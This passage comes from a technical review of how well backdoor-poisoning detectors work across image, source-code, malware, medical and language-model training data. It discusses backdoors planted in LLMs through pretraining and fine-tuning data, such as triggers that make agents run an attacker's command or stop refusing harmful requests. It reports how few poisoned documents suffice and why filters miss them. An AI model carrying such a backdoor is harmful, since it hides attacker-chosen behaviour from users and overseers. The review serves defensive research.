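Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between the representations of images i and j, which is at most 1, and g_j is 1 for verified poison and 0 for verified clean images. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. Since there are ten times as many clean as poisoned references, each poisoned reference needs about ten times the weight of a clean one. At τ = 13, a value that the paper reports for the chosen network size, the suspect image must be more similar to the verified poison by ln(10)/13, or about 0.18. (Another table in the paper gives τ = 3.5, which would require a difference of 0.65.)

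Han and colleagues report recall only for three attacks without a trigger. SAGE found between 480 and 500 of 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and flagged at most about 1% of the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet it found only half of the poison. For the four clean-label backdoors on which they also tested SPECTRE, they report attack success after retraining:

| Attack | No defense | Confusion training | SAGE |
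|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| Patch on selected images | 89.7% | 80.7% | 27.2% |
| Blend on selected images | 93.8% | 56.8% | 46.2% |
| Wave pattern on selected images | 93.7% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

SAGE weakened all four attacks, but a backdoor that works in a quarter to a half of attempts is still a serious threat.

Collecting the 22 samples also requires examining many more images, because someone has to find the two poisoned ones. With 1% poison, an expert who recognizes every poisoned image would have to examine about 200 random images on average. But Han and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zeng and others in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that still carried a plausible label. At that miss rate, the expected number rises to about 1,400.

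### Where the trusted samples come from

Researchers usually have an ideal trusted set. Qi and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, took theirs from the official test images, which were unpoisoned and come from the same source as the training data. A real defender might take new photographs, use a supplier they trust or check part of the suspect dataset by hand.

New photographs used as trusted samples can differ from the training data. To measure the effect, Pan and colleagues used ASSET to search for patch poison in CIFAR-10 with trusted images from other datasets. With images from CIFAR-100, ASSET found 98.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the clean ones. With STL-10, another collection of everyday objects, it found 87.3% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. With German traffic signs, it flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones.

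Class balance among the clean references can matter more than their number. When Han and colleagues drew the clean references for SAGE at random instead of taking two from each class, the number of clean images removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. They also needed about five confirmed poisoned images instead of two to reach similar recall.

A smaller trusted set mainly increases false alarms. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, confusion training still found at least 84.3% of the poison in each of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks, but the false positive rate rose to as much as 21.4%. Clean accuracy after retraining stayed above 91%. With only ten trusted images, ASSET found at least 98.2% of the poison, with a false positive rate of at most 1.0%. Pan and colleagues tested this only on the patch and Blend attacks with 5% poison, which are among the easiest to detect.

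A small amount of poison in the trusted set can defeat a detector. Pan and colleagues found that ten poisoned images among 1,000 made the detection method ASSET ineffective. A random sample of 1,000 images from a dataset with 1% poison contains that many on average. A person checking the sample would notice a stop sign labeled "speed limit", but if the labels look correct and inspectors miss 86% of the poison, eight or nine of the ten would remain.

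The other methods have the same weakness in principle. In confusion training, a stickered sign among the trusted images would receive random labels, which would weaken the link between the sticker and "speed limit" that the method needs to preserve. In the SCR example, a trusted sign at (4, 6) would reproduce the stickered signs exactly and leave no residual. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned image among SAGE's references would distort the score, but they did not test by how much. Zeng and others reported that five earlier defenses that rely on trusted data failed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned, and that one of them failed with a single poisoned image among 100.

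## Detection on source code, malware and medical data

Nearly all the tests described so far used small images of everyday objects, digits or traffic signs. Every image in such a dataset has the same format, each class covers a fairly narrow range of things, and the classes are often the same size. Computer programs, network traffic and medical scans lack some or all of these properties. There is more evidence on detection in source code than in the other two.

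### A poisoned code sample

Many code models learn from functions paired with a name or short description, and then generate that text for new functions. An attacker poisons a pair by altering the function without changing what it does and replacing its name or description. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, inserted dead code, which never runs. One of their triggers was `if random() < 0: print("fail")`, which never prints anything because the random number is never negative.

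Attackers can use three kinds of triggers. A fixed trigger is the same piece of dead code in every sample. A grammatical trigger varies the dead code at random, for example by using a different impossible condition each time. An adaptive trigger renames variables to suit each function.

Searching for dead code doesn't reliably find backdoor triggers. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi point out that even a leading industrial compiler doesn't recognize that the condition sin(x) < −2 is always false. People also have trouble spotting triggers made by renaming variables. In a study by Yang, Xu and others (2024), they identified only 4.45% of the poisoned samples.

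### The first tests on code

A description is a sequence of words, so the defender can't examine the data class by class. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore calculated the spectral score over the whole dataset at once. They also found that one direction was often too few, probably because a change to a program's structure affects its representation in several directions. Their score is the length of a sample's projection onto the top k singular vectors:

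τ_i = √( Σ ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v_j)² ), summed over j = 1, ..., k.

With k = 1, this gives the same ranking as the original method. The experiments used k = 10 and kept the original removal factor of 1.5.

The tests used two networks that predict a function's name. A BiLSTM reads the code word by word, while code2seq reads paths through its syntax tree. In both, an encoder turns the program into vectors and a decoder writes the name from them. The defender can inspect either the encoder's output or the context vectors, which are weighted mixtures of encoder vectors that the decoder uses for each word of the name. The table shows recall on about 490,000 Java functions when every poisoned function had the name "create entry".

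| Trigger | Poison in dataset | BiLSTM, encoder output | BiLSTM, context vectors | code2seq, encoder output | code2seq, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Fixed | 5% | 100% | 100% | 17.6% | 96.9% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 3.9% | 0% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 99.9% | 100% | 6.0% | 96.0% |

The better representation depended on the network, and a defender who doesn't know which functions are poisoned can't measure recall to choose between them. High recall also didn't always stop the attack. With code2seq and 5% grammatical poison, the method missed 4% of the poisoned functions, or about 1,000, and the attack still succeeded 31.6% of the time after retraining.

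### How far the usual settings are from the best

Later studies of code models adopted k = 10 and the factor of 1.5 as standard settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether other settings work better. They poisoned Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of open-source code, and gave each the description "This function is load from the disk safely." A model with this backdoor could describe dangerous code as harmless. They trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, on data that was 1%, 5% or 10% poisoned with each kind of trigger, and every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

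They then varied three settings of the spectral score:

- the number of singular vectors k (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50),
- the model that supplies the representations (CodeBERT or the newer CodeT5),
- the share of the dataset to remove (10% or 15%).

The experiments did not compare layers. Running all 252 combinations of the 28 settings and nine attacks took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics processors. The table shows attack success after removal and retraining.

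| Trigger | Poison in dataset | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine cases, by an average of 41.7 points. In one of those six, the usual and best settings tied at 0%. In the other five, the average improvement was 50 points, although it was only one point for grammatical triggers at 10% poison. At 5% poison, some of the gain probably came from removing more data, since the best settings removed 15% of the dataset and the usual one removed 7.5%.

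The number of singular vectors, k, mattered most when poison was rare. At 1% poison, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average with k of 10 or more, and 97.8% with k of 3 or less. As with images, rare poison probably did not dominate the first few singular vectors. At 5% and 10% poison, small values of k did better by only 6 and 2 points. These differences are within the margin of error, so the advice to use few vectors against large amounts of poison has weak support.

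Of the two representation models, CodeBERT did better on average against the two dead-code triggers and CodeT5 against renamed variables, but these differences were also uncertain. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered average attack success from 78.4% to 67.3%. The best settings changed output quality on clean test functions by at most about one point on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference descriptions on a scale from 0 to 100.

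The percentages suggest that the tests used few triggered functions. For example, 28.07% is 16 out of 57. If the number of triggered functions was proportional to the poisoning rate, the tests at 1% used about a dozen.

This makes the results on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, hard to interpret. At 1% poison, raising k from 10 to 50 reduced attack success from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive one. But the share of clean data after filtering hardly changed, so the improvement may be due to chance. The fixed trigger still worked every time, even though, judging by the reported figures, the filter had removed more than 90% of the poison.

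Le and colleagues also looked at which functions the score misclassified under the adaptive attack. With CodeBERT, the functions it flagged, poisoned or clean, were shorter on average than the poisoned ones it missed, while with CodeT5 they were longer. The main directions of variation thus seem to reflect the length of the code as well as the trigger, and clean functions of an unusual length are wrongly flagged.

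### Choosing settings without knowing the poison

Retraining a model for every setting is expensive, so researchers often compare settings by recall. Le and colleagues found that recall was a poor guide. Its rank correlation with the protection after retraining was 0.31, where 1 would mean that both put the settings in the same order. The share of clean samples in the data that remains, or negative predictive value (NPV), had a correlation of 0.76. If p is the poisoning rate, r the share of data removed and R the recall, then

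NPV = 1 − p(1 − R)/(1 − r).

Part of this advantage comes from pooling. Le and colleagues combined attacks with different poisoning rates, and NPV depends on the poisoning rate p while recall does not. When p and r are fixed, the two measures rank all settings identically, so the correlations they report at 5% poison alone, −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for NPV, are hard to explain.

A defender can't calculate NPV either, so Le and colleagues propose estimating whether the poisoning rate is high or low and choosing k accordingly. If the test data comes from the same poisoned source as the training data, a backdoored model gets an unusually high BLEU score because it reproduces the attacker's sentence. A clean model scored 17.7. With 10% poison in both datasets, the score rose to about 26, while with 1% it stayed between 17.4 and 19.5. A score far above published results would therefore suggest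 a high poisoning rate. The check fails if the test data is clean, and a normal score could mean either a little poison or none.

### Insecure code without a trigger

An attacker can also replace secure code with a working but vulnerable version and leave its description unchanged. Such samples have no trigger, so this is not strictly a backdoor, but it poses a similar danger to developers who use the model. Improta tested detectors on this kind of poison with three code generators and 1,200 training samples.

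The best F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, with CodeT5+ and 20% poison. At that setting, half of the flagged samples were poisoned, but the method found only a quarter of the poisoned samples. The best F1 score for activation clustering was 0.40. Improta measured the quality of the generated code but not how often it was vulnerable, so the models may have learned the attack too weakly for either method to detect it.

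Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, did better. With 60 poisoned samples (5%), it found 35 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. With 240 poisoned samples, it found 149 and wrongly flagged 38 clean ones. Semgrep needs no trained model, because it looks for the vulnerability itself. However, careless programmers also write vulnerable code, and Semgrep flagged 91 samples in the clean dataset.

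### Malware and network traffic

A malware classifier usually works on a table in which each row describes one program with numbers such as its file size and how many functions it imports. The columns have very different scales and often contain a few extreme values. The "benign" class includes programs as different as calculators and video games, so it consists of many small groups. Programs built with the same installer may share dozens of values, just as poisoned samples share a trigger. Many malware classifiers are collections of decision trees, which have no hidden layers to inspect.

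*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) describes a defense that does not use these layers. It looks for dense clusters in a chosen subset of the features and isolates the suspicious clusters step by step. It targets clean-label attacks, in which the attacker gives harmless programs an unusual combination of feature values and later gives malware the same combination.

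*Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) tested another defense on EMBER, a large dataset of features from Windows programs. Classifiers trained on the poisoned data detected only 3.4% of malware with the trigger, and the defense raised this to 93.2%. But classifiers trained on clean data also often missed this malware, detecting as little as 3.6% of it, so the improvement is weak evidence that the defense removes poison.

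The spectral score sometimes works on tabular data. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) reports that it clearly separates clean from poisoned samples in TabNet, a neural network for tables, on datasets that include loan records. This suggests that variety within the benign class is a bigger obstacle than the tabular format.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) relies on a human analyst to find a backdoor in a network traffic classifier. The attack labeled malicious connections "benign" and set one feature, the maximum time-to-live of their data packets, to 66. The classifier was 99.38% accurate on clean data, and the backdoor worked 99.86% of the time. The defender calculates how much each feature contributed to every "benign" prediction and clusters the results, which exposed the heavy influence of time-to-live. The clustering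 can't distinguish a suspicious feature from a useful one, so the analyst has to know that time-to-live is a poor indicator of whether traffic is malicious.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning only 0.001% of the training data, or ten records in a million. A detector that found all ten and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean records would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Spelter and colleagues examine the model instead of the individual records. They search for the features that the trigger uses and compare the model's behavior with that of a distilled baseline, a model trained to imitate another.

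### Medical images and rare diseases

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* tests both methods on 4,708 chest X-rays, each reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. Tamang added a white square to images of pneumonia and labeled them "normal". These poisoned images made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the dataset, or about 4%, 16% or 28% of the "normal" class. At every rate, activation clustering found at least 99.5% of them on average, and it flagged nothing in the unpoisoned data. At the 1% rate, it did far better than on MNIST, perhaps because normal chest X-rays look much alike.

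The spectral score's AUROC fell from 98.6% at the lowest poisoning rate to 89.4% at the highest because Tamang's percentile scores also put the most unusual pneumonia images near the top. Even a perfect ranking within the "normal" class would have given 98.6%, 94.1% and 90.0% at the three rates, very close to the measured values, so the method did not get worse at separating the images as the rate rose.

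The dataset has only two classes, both common, so the experiment can't show whether the detectors would delete rare but genuine cases. There seems to be no good study of this question, but the way the algorithms work suggests they might. *RPP* (2026) notes that healthy samples can outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to one, and reports that existing defenses get much worse as the imbalance grows. If a hospital has 100,000 healthy scans and 100 cancer scans, and assumes at most 50 samples are poisoned, the original spectral method removes 75 scans from each class, leaving only 25 cancer scans.

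Removing a fixed percentage of each class avoids this but can still delete rare forms of a disease. Suppose 30 of 3,000 cancer scans show an unusual tumor. If the network learns to recognize it, these scans may form a small, tight group with a shared feature and label, like poisoned samples. If the network doesn't learn it, the scans have a high loss, which other detectors treat as a sign of poison. Even the retraining test from activation clustering could fail, because a network retrained without these scans might classify them as healthy.

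A model trained without these scans might miss every patient with that tumor. If the tumor were equally rare in the test data, the share of cancers the model detects would fall by at most one percentage point. A hospital would therefore have to measure accuracy separately for each diagnosis, and it may have too few test cases of the rarest ones to notice the loss.

### Different suppliers and different costs

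The source of the data affects what a defender can do with a suspicious group of examples. Anyone can publish code, and malware collections contain files that attackers made, so asking the supplier may be impossible or pointless. Scans usually come from known hospitals, which can check the original records. But scans from one hospital may also share a text label or scanner setting, which could make a harmless group look suspicious.

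The harm from false alarms also differs across these fields. Removing thousands of ordinary functions from a code model's training data has little effect, because many similar ones remain. If the only examples of an unusual but legitimate program are removed from a malware classifier's training data, the classifier may later block that program on customers' computers. In medicine, the safest response to an alarm is to have a specialist examine the scan before anyone deletes it. This is realistic for the 75 cancer scans in the example above, but reviewing 15% of a source code dataset of 400,000 functions would mean reading 60,000 functions.

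## Poisoned text in the training of large language models

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers train the model on much smaller sets of example answers, human preferences and practice tasks to make it an assistant or agent. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage. The detectors described so far need substantial changes to work on post-training data, and they hardly apply to pre-training data.

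### Why the classical detectors do not fit

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE compare samples with the same label, but web pages have no labels. A defender could treat the whole corpus as one class, as Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi did with code. But a web corpus contains recipes, court rulings and forum posts in many languages, so its main directions of variation would mostly reflect subject and language. Sorting the documents by topic first would help only if the attacker kept to a few topics.

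Most data inspection also requires training a throwaway network that learns the backdoor. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier twice takes little compute, but pre-training is usually the most expensive step in building a language model, and few developers would do it twice. A smaller throwaway model would need less compute but might not learn the backdoor, since small models learned it much less well in the agent experiments described below. DP-SGD avoids the second run but can make an epoch up to 80 times slower. If the poison is found only after training, the model may have to be retrained from scratch, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which also notes that web-scale datasets are the hardest to vet.

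Some defenses also rely on a classifier's small set of possible outputs, which a language model lacks. Activation clustering's retraining test, for example, compares predicted classes, whereas a language model scores every token in its vocabulary for each token it writes. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), which introduces a detector called GraCeFul, therefore considers such defenses impractical for models that generate text.

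### How few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger, a behavior that is easy to measure without post-training.

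The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet attacking it took no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to stop refusing harmful requests if a trigger was present. For a fixed number of poisoned samples, raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack succeeded.

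If this pattern holds for larger models, it favors the attacker, because a bigger corpus weakens any detector that relies on the poisoned share of the data without making the attack harder. However, the experiments covered simple behaviors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training. In a separate test, further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

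### A backdoor that survived clean post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more harmful behavior and followed it through post-training. They tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent issue an attacker's command on a user's computer. They pre-trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent.

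The table shows how often the finished agents produced the attacker's command when the trigger was present, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 samples | Success per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The widely reported figure of 92.7% comes from the middle column. For each test prompt, Hu and colleagues had the agent respond 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if at least one response contained the command. They argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent receives the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But when a user gives the agent a single triggered request, the chance that the response contains the command is about 51%.

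These results are for a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests. With a rare string as the trigger, the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter agent worked at least once on 10.5% of prompts, and in 1.8% of individual samples. If every sample had the same 1.8% chance, it would have worked at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of prompts. So the backdoor must have worked repeatedly on some prompts and not at all on most. Results also varied widely between training runs, with the middle column of the table ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

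Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's figure was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. Tests without the trigger would not have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones and produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples on tasks without a trigger.

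This attack needed far more poison than the 250 documents in the earlier study. 0.1% of the corpus was about 500,000 documents, judging by the document counts that Hu and colleagues give for lower rates. In single runs with 250 documents, none of the agents produced the command after post-training. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent produced it on 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used. The amount of poison an attacker needs therefore depends on the behavior and on the training that follows. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but lacked the computing budget to test this.

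### The spectral condition at one document per million

If clean documents average about 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 study was trained on about 260 million of them, so the 250 poisoned documents were about one in a million. Lemma 3.1, the guarantee for spectral signatures, requires the clean and poisoned means to be at least √(6/ε) standard deviations (σ) apart, where ε is the poisoned fraction. That is about 2,400σ at ε = 0.000001, compared with 11σ at 5% poison. The poisoned bird images in the CIFAR-10 experiment were about 4σ from the clean ones.

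The lemma is conservative, but a rougher calculation is not much more encouraging. At such a small share, poison at distance δ adds only about εδ² to the variance in its direction. Even if clean documents vary very little in that direction, the poison determines the main direction of variance only when εδ² exceeds σ², which requires a distance of about 1,000σ.

The guarantee for the simplified SPECTRE requires only about twice the distance when the poison falls from 5% to one document per million. But it also requires d²/ε³ samples. At one poisoned document per million, that is 4 × 10²⁰ documents for representations of just 20 dimensions, more than 100 billion times the size of a billion-document corpus.

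A defender could instead search for unusual strings that recur in many documents, since this doesn't depend on what share of the training data is poisoned. Hu and colleagues point out that their more successful trigger contains no rare string, so such a filter would have little to detect.

### Filters for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a defender to examine every sample closely, and researchers usually poison at least 1% of the samples. Some recent filters use a language model's internal signals. CUBE, from 2022, clusters the samples by their representations after a first round of training. GraCeFul computes each sample's gradient for the model's output layer, reduces it to 32 numbers, uses these to split the samples into two clusters, and discards the smaller one. This method closely resembles activation clustering, but uses gradients instead of activations,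 and it has the same weakness of finding two clusters even in clean data.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid clustering by scoring each sample on its own:

1. Before fine-tuning, compute the sample's gradient for the output layer, which is a matrix.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values s_1, ..., s_16 of part of this matrix. They measure how strongly the gradient acts in each of its main directions.
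3. Divide each by their sum to get shares p_j, and compute H = −Σ p_j ln p_j / ln 16.
4. Plot the scores of all samples, look for a valley between a low and a high peak, and remove the samples above it. If there is no clear valley, use a threshold of 0.7.

A gradient with a single direction has H = 0, one with two equal directions has H = 0.25, and one with 16 equal directions has H = 1. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned samples score high because the model learns both the ordinary task and the trigger from them, which spreads the gradient over more directions. Since this signal is present before fine-tuning, the defender doesn't need a throwaway model that has learned the backdoor.

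The next table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets. The recall figures are from tests with four attacks that each poisoned 10% of the dataset. The last two columns show the false positive rate when nothing was poisoned.

| Method | Recall | False positives, range | False positives, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98.2–100% | 8.8–43.2% | 26.6% |
| GraCeFul | 88.5–100% | 4.3–47.5% | 20.6% |
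| GradSentry | 100% | 0.06–10.6% | 2.8% |

All three filters reduced attack success to 0.3% or less, even where GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned samples. GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% when Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, and when they tried to evade it by making poisoned samples look more ordinary. They acknowledge that an attacker who directly minimizes GradSentry's score might do better.

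GradSentry's score may partly measure the length of the answer, which could explain some of its success. The gradient is a sum with one term for each token that the model has to predict. If training covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, the gradient of a three-token answer can have at most three directions. The answers in these datasets are typically short, and every attack made them longer. A test on datasets with long clean answers would show how much length matters.

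Results for clustering can vary greatly between studies. With the same attack, dataset, model and poisoning rate, CUBE's F1 score was 25.3% in the GraCeFul paper and 71.0% in the GradSentry paper. CUBE found all the poison both times, so these scores imply that it wrongly removed about 66% of the clean samples in the first study and 9% in the second.

Filtering by loss can fail completely if the defender is wrong about whether poisoned samples have higher or lower loss than clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test on three tasks in which a filter ranked samples by their loss after two epochs of fine-tuning on poisoned data. When high loss was treated as the sign of poisoning, the AUROC was 2.9% on one task and 0.0% on the other two. Nearly every poisoned sample had a lower loss than nearly every clean one, so removing high-loss samples would have removed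 almost only clean data. Reversing the ranking would have given an AUROC of at least 97%. This matches the observation behind anti-backdoor learning that models learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones.

The same study tested a filter that removes text GPT-2, an older language model, predicts poorly. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, the filter detected 2.8% of the poison in one task and none of the poison with a semantic trigger. Again, the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text.

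General anomaly detectors for text did no better against a related attack, in which poisoned samples make a model leak private training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares three such detectors and a language model that judged each sample's quality. Most configurations found none of the poisoned samples, because they looked like ordinary, relevant question-and-answer pairs.

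Backdoor poisoning is much easier to detect once someone has seen the backdoor at work. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that traces a bad output back to the training samples that most likely caused it. With 5% of 5,000 samples poisoned, its AUPR was nearly 100%. Older tracing methods that compare only gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned samples were very similar. The method can help after an incident, but it can't find a backdoor whose trigger nobody has encountered.

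### False alarms among a billion documents

A false positive rate that is harmless in a fine-tuning dataset can be a problem in a pre-training corpus. Suppose a filter finds all 1,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion.

| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Clean documents lost | Lost per poisoned document found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | GradSentry, best datasets | 600,000 | 600 |
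| 2.8% | GradSentry, average | 28 million | 28,000 |
| 5% | Limit in the GPT-2 test | 50 million | 50,000 |
| 20.6% | GraCeFul, average | 206 million | 206,000 |

A developer could probably tolerate losing a random 2.8% of a corpus, but a filter for unusual documents would probably remove a larger share of the text in rare languages and on specialized subjects. Checking the 28 million flagged documents by hand is unrealistic. At one minute each, it would take one person about 470,000 hours, or roughly 260 years of full-time work.

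GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample with a 7-billion-parameter model, so 1,000 processors could score a billion documents in 6 to 14 hours, although long documents would take longer. A bigger obstacle than computing time is that the score may not separate poisoned web pages from clean ones. A web page gives the model hundreds of tokens to predict, so its gradient may spread over many directions with or without poison. Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and say that pre-training needs further study.

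Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter for pre-training data needs near-perfect recall, but their results suggest that partial filtering can still help. In single runs with the rare string, cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of the corpus reduced the share of successful prompts from 20.0% to 0.8%. A filter with 90% recall might therefore have stopped most of that attack. But an attacker who expects such a filter can publish ten times as many documents. If an attack needs 250 documents and the attacker gets 2,500 into the corpus, a filter with 90% recall still leaves the 250 needed.

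### Data provenance and checks on actions

Since filters are unreliable at this scale, researchers recommend controlling where the data comes from. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text, as well as screening for poison. This requires provenance records, which show where each document came from and who could have changed it.

Provenance also makes detection somewhat easier by narrowing the search. If all the poison comes from the least trusted 1% of a corpus, its share there is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. The distance that Lemma 3.1 requires then falls from about 2,400σ to 245σ, which is still far too large. Provenance is more useful after a discovery, because a developer who finds one poisoned document can remove everything else from the same source.

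A website that a developer trusts can still carry an attacker's text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* points out that many sites routinely publish material from outside contributors. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Strict rules about sources do the most harm in languages with little text to spare. *BhashaGuard* (2026), which describes a defense for Hindi models, notes that large and reliable clean datasets may not exist for such languages.

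Provenance is more useful in post-training, where datasets are smaller and usually come from known suppliers, but the developer has to trace models as well as data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes both poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as ways to make coding agents run malicious code. It classes both as supply-chain attacks, which reach a developer through components that someone else made.

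A model can contain a backdoor even if its training data is clean. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), an attacker can plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. Inspecting the training data would not reveal such a backdoor, but Microsoft's researchers report that advanced AI agents can detect the unusual changes to the weights. A company that downloads a finished model often has no training data to inspect. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a benchmark for this situation, in which a tester has only the model and tries to recover the trigger.

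Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does than to guarantee clean data. Their backdoor can do harm only if the agent runs a particular command, whatever the trigger. They recommend running agents in isolated environments with as few permissions as possible, screening commands before they run, and requiring a person to approve risky ones. These checks offer less protection when the harmful action is hard to recognize. For example, a backdoored coding assistant could write subtly insecure programs while each command it runs looks normal.

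## What the methods share, where they differ and what can be guaranteed

All the methods described so far need the full training dataset and look for a difference between how a network treats the trigger and how it treats ordinary features. The table compares the main ones. Its count of training runs includes the run that trains the final model.

| Method | What else the defender needs | Signal | Training runs | Result | Main failure |
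|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | A guess at the poison count | Distance along a class's main direction | 2 | Cleaned dataset | Rare poison, which doesn't determine the main direction |
| Activation clustering | A limit for cluster size or shape | A class that splits into two groups | 2, plus up to 2 per class for the retraining test | Cleaned dataset | Poison that is rare or close to half of its class |
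| SPECTRE | A guess at the poison count | Distance after robust whitening | 2 | Cleaned dataset | Poison that outnumbers clean samples in its class |
| Confusion training | Trusted samples | Labels the network still predicts when ordinary features no longer help | 7, some on small subsets | Cleaned dataset | Triggers that resemble features of the class |
| ASSET | Trusted samples | High loss after training with opposite goals | 3, plus a small filter | Cleaned dataset | Poison among the trusted samples |
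| SCR | Trusted, labeled samples of every class | A shared shift that trusted samples can't explain | 2 | Cleaned dataset | Attacks on most classes at once |
| SAGE | Trusted samples and confirmed poison | Similarity to the confirmed poison | 2 | Cleaned dataset | Incomplete removal of the backdoor |
| RPP | About 100 trusted samples | Predictions that barely change under noise | 2 | Cleaned dataset | Classes of very unequal size |
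| GradSentry | Nothing | Gradient spread over many directions | 1 | Cleaned fine-tuning data | Untested on pre-training text |
| DP-SGD | Control of training | High loss under clipping and noise | 1 or 2 | Safer model or cleaned dataset | Frequent poison; low accuracy on photographs |
| Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | Control of training | Low loss early in training | 1 | Safer model | Triggers that the network learns slowly |
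| Decoupling | Control of training | High loss on top of label-free features | 1, in stages | Safer model | Datasets on which label-free features are poor |
| HARVEY | Control of training | Low loss in a network trained to learn the backdoor | 3 | Cleaned dataset and model | Triggers that the network learns slowly |

Some of these methods need a network that has learned the backdoor, and others need one that has not. A defender can't check whether the network has learned it, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. If a detector flags nothing, the dataset may be clean, or the network may have learned the backdoor too weakly for the detector to find it.

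### A list of samples or a safer model

Data inspection produces a list of suspicious samples. People can review the list, restore the harmless samples and trace the rest to a supplier. The defender can also clean the data once and train any number of models on it, including types of network the detector doesn't work with.

An in-training defense can succeed without a complete list of the poisoned samples. ABL needs to isolate only some of them, and DP-SGD can suppress a backdoor even if nobody ranks the samples. But the poison stays in the dataset, and anyone who later trains a network on it without a defense gets the backdoor.

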